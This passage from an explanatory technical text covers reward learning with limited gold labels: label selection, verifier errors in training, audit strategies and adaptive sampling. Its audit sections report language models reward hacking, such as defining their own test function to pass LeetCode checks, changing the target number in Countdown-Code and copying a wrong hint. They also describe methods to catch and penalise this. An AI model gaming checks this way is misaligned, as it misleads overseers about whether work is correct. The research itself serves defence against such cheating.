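The last step approximates the exact gain with less computation. For single answers, the second step only measures how similar an answer is to those that already look best. In the four-kinds example at k = 3.29, those are all A answers, so without the mixture the company would label only A. If half of the weight came from the recorded data, it would label D first. Once D also had nine labels, the company would alternate between D and C, unless D's outcomes had moved it to the top of the ranking. In most experiments, however, the researchers selected 64 steps at a time without updating the scores in between. If the company did the same, it would use a whole batch of labels on D.

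In a small simulated problem where the linear assumptions held exactly, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the reward the policy earned with all 4,096 labels, while random selection needed 132. The exact gain and its approximation performed equally well. The table gives the percentage of distinct states that different rules had to label to reach 95% in three harder tasks, with features learned from data.

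| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 2.79 | 2.51 | 2.88 |
| Running robot | 0.71 | 2.49 | 4.10 | 7.06 |

Choosing steps by uncertainty alone can select ones that no good policy would take, while choosing by reachability alone depends on value estimates that may be wrong. In the mazes, an existing method that chooses labels to distinguish between good policies came closer, at 0.32% and 0.64%. The percentages are small because the datasets are large. For the running robot, with 200,000 recorded steps, 0.71% is up to 1,400 labels. The simulator also supplied every label immediately and without systematic error.

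### Checking answers during training

Other researchers collect labels while the policy is training. They study tasks such as programming, where a quick automatic check, called a verifier, supplies the reward but sometimes accepts a wrong answer. The verifier's result serves as the proxy label, and the result of a slower, more reliable check, called an audit, serves as the gold label.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the quick check alone cannot reveal its own errors. Suppose it accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If the wrong one were right and the right one wrong, the check would still accept both, and every reward and every update to the model would be the same. Three limits follow for any method that sees only the training record:

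- It raises an alarm just as often when every accepted answer is right as when some are wrong.
- For any accepted answer, it mislabels that answer at least half the time in one of the cases that fit the record.
- It cannot guarantee that accepted errors become rarer without correct answers becoming rarer too.

The argument resembles the one about two reward functions that differ only on D. It covers every possible split of accepted answers into right and wrong, so it does not rule out a monitor that uses outside information about which answers tend to be wrong.

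Moya and colleagues audit a random share of the accepted answers. They estimate which change to the model would make the errors they caught more likely, and remove the part of that change that would also alter the overall acceptance rate. They then push the model in the opposite direction while continuing to train on the verifier's reward. Acceptance rises as fast as before, so any probability removed from the errors goes to correct answers. The proof assumes very small updates, a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and audits that cover every error the model makes.

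In their experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The partial audits probably worked so well because copying the hint was the main way to cheat, which made each error they caught informative about the others.

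### Which answers to audit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compare ways to spend a limited number of audits. They use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods that subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and usually divide by the standard deviation. The result is an answer's *advantage*. If m of K answers pass the quick check and the rest all fail in the same way, the advantage of a passing answer is

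√( (K − 1)(K − m) / (Km) ).

Training reinforces an error most strongly when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16 answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, and 0.56 if it is one of 12. The researchers start with the groups that have the fewest passes and audit every passing answer in them, then move to groups with more passes until they have used the budget.

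They also reward each error they catch less than a failed answer, by the same margin that they reward a pass more. In one task, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught error earns −2.5. If caught errors earned 0.5, like failures, a group in which every passing answer was an error would have equal rewards throughout, and the model would learn nothing from it. With −2.5, training pushes against the errors as strongly as it would have pushed towards them if they had gone uncaught.

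The researchers tested the rule on LeetCode programming problems, where a model with 4 billion parameters could cheat by defining its own test function and running it to pass. About a quarter of its answers used this trick at the start, and the budget allowed the researchers to audit a third of the passing answers. Auditing groups with few passes first nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. In the last ten of 40 steps, 36% to 52% of answers still used the trick when the researchers audited groups in random order, and 46% to 56% did when they audited randomly chosen single answers. The rule also used about half as many audits, because fewer answers passed once the cheating had nearly stopped.

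A standard alternative is to divide the deduction for each caught error by its chance of being audited, which gives the right reward on average. In Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the model can cheat by changing the target number, each passing answer had a 28% chance of being audited. An error that should earn −0.8 therefore earns −5.94 when caught and keeps its reward of 1.2 otherwise. The method also brought cheating below 1%, but accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with Li and colleagues' rule.

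Li and colleagues also tested a correction from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), who had studied how to estimate full test suite results from a limited number of audits but had not trained a model. That correction audits whole groups and adjusts the advantages instead of the rewards, again dividing each adjustment by the probability of an audit. In Countdown-Code, it ended 8.0 to 11.5 points lower. Sakib and colleagues had recommended auditing groups with more passes, because this makes the estimates less noisy. Li and colleagues audit groups with fewer passes, where an uncaught error does the most harm in training.

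The correction must have done worse because of the noise in its updates and the way it distributed its audits. Its average update was not the cause, because auditing every passing answer gives the same average update and ended within about two points of the researchers' rule, which used only 28% as many audits. Most of the gap closed when the researchers shifted the correction's audits towards groups with few passes, though they tried this in a single run and used 5,250 extra verdicts to choose the audit probabilities.

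Their own rule can also fail. With a budget of enough gold labels for 10% of passing answers on the LeetCode problems, 40% to 45% of answers still involved cheating at the end. In one run with the same budget, the correction from Sakib and colleagues reduced cheating to 0.8%. The company's budget is far smaller than that used in these tests.

These methods correct or penalise the errors that audits catch, but a passing answer that nobody audits keeps its full reward. None of them uses a lower bound. A developer could combine them with a lower-bound reward, but neither Moya and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this.

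### The price of choosing labels adaptively

If the company uses ratings to choose which conversations to follow up, its gold sample is no longer random. Suppose half of the C answers have ratings near 0.9 that overstate the outcome by 0.15, and the other half have ratings near 0.7 that understate it by 0.05. The true average correction is −0.05. If the company follows up the first group four times as often, the average correction in its sample is −0.11.

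Weighting can remove this bias if the company sets and records each conversation's chance of selection beforehand. In the method that Ameur and colleagues use to evaluate AI agents, the estimate is the average over all conversations of

proxy label + (R / p) × (gold label − proxy label),

where p is the chance of selection and R is 1 if the company obtained the gold label and 0 otherwise. A conversation with a 1% chance of selection then counts a hundred times when the company selects it, so the method needs a minimum probability to limit the noise. If the company follows up more C answers but picks them at random within C, it does not need weights for C's bound, only for averages over several kinds.

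The most efficient plan for estimating a single average sets p in proportion to how unpredictable the outcome is, subject to the minimum. Ameur and colleagues estimate this unpredictability in a first round of random audits and apply the plan in a second. In their simulations, giving every case the same chance of an audit raised the variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal plan. Careful selection therefore improved measurement only slightly in those simulations, although it determined the outcome of training in the LeetCode experiments.

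The company also raises its risk of a false bound if it keeps adding C labels until C's bound passes A's. With k = 1.645, checking at 9 labels and again at 16 gives about an 8% chance that at least one bound is false, compared with 5% for a single check. If the checks continue indefinitely, any fixed k will eventually produce a false bound.

Ameur and colleagues' intervals for repeated checks avoid this by using imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, the company starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each conversation that the average differs from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The company rules out a value when the stake for that value reaches 20, and the remaining values form an interval that is valid whenever the company stops. The company may also change its audit probabilities along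 the way, as long as it bases them only on earlier results and keeps them above the minimum.

With normal errors and a known standard deviation, a bound of this type can use a multiplier of about 2.8 for samples of 9 to 16 labels, compared with 1.645 for a single check. Since k = 3.29 is larger than 2.8, the company could check C's bound after every new label and still have 95% assurance. It could not also use that margin to claim that the bounds for 100 kinds hold simultaneously. The elliptical width in SURE also stays valid when earlier results determine the next label, because its much larger multiplier already allows for this.

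The guarantee for repeated checks applies to a fixed agent on independently drawn tasks. Retraining the company's assistant changes the average value of its answers. The bound for C can carry over only if the new C answers are worth as much on average as the old ones. That is doubtful, because training favours the C answers with the highest ratings.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In all the experiments on choosing labels, verdicts arrived within seconds or minutes. If each verdict took six months, the 40 training steps in Li and colleagues' tests would take 20 years. SURE's easiest maze needed up to 475 labels, or eight batches of 64, which would take four years. Old labels would also go out of date during that time.

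The company can avoid some of the delay by following up old conversations. If the assistant gave C advice six months ago, those outcomes already exist, and the company could ask for seven of them today. This does not work for a new kind of advice such as D. Its reward is at the floor, so at k = 3.29 and β = 0.05, training cuts D's odds relative to A by a factor of about 8,000. The assistant then stops giving D advice before any outcomes arrive. To learn whether D works, the company would have to keep giving it to some users for months without knowing whether it harms them, which would be unacceptable for some medical or financial advice.

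A check such as asking users after two weeks would give information sooner, but its answers would be another proxy label, and the company would need final outcomes to find out how biased they are.

No rule for choosing which users to contact can make up for outcomes that never arrive. The company doesn't control who replies, so weighting by the chance of selection does not remove the bias from missing replies. If nobody can observe the outcomes of a kind of advice, its reward stays at the floor unless the company assumes something about the advice's value.
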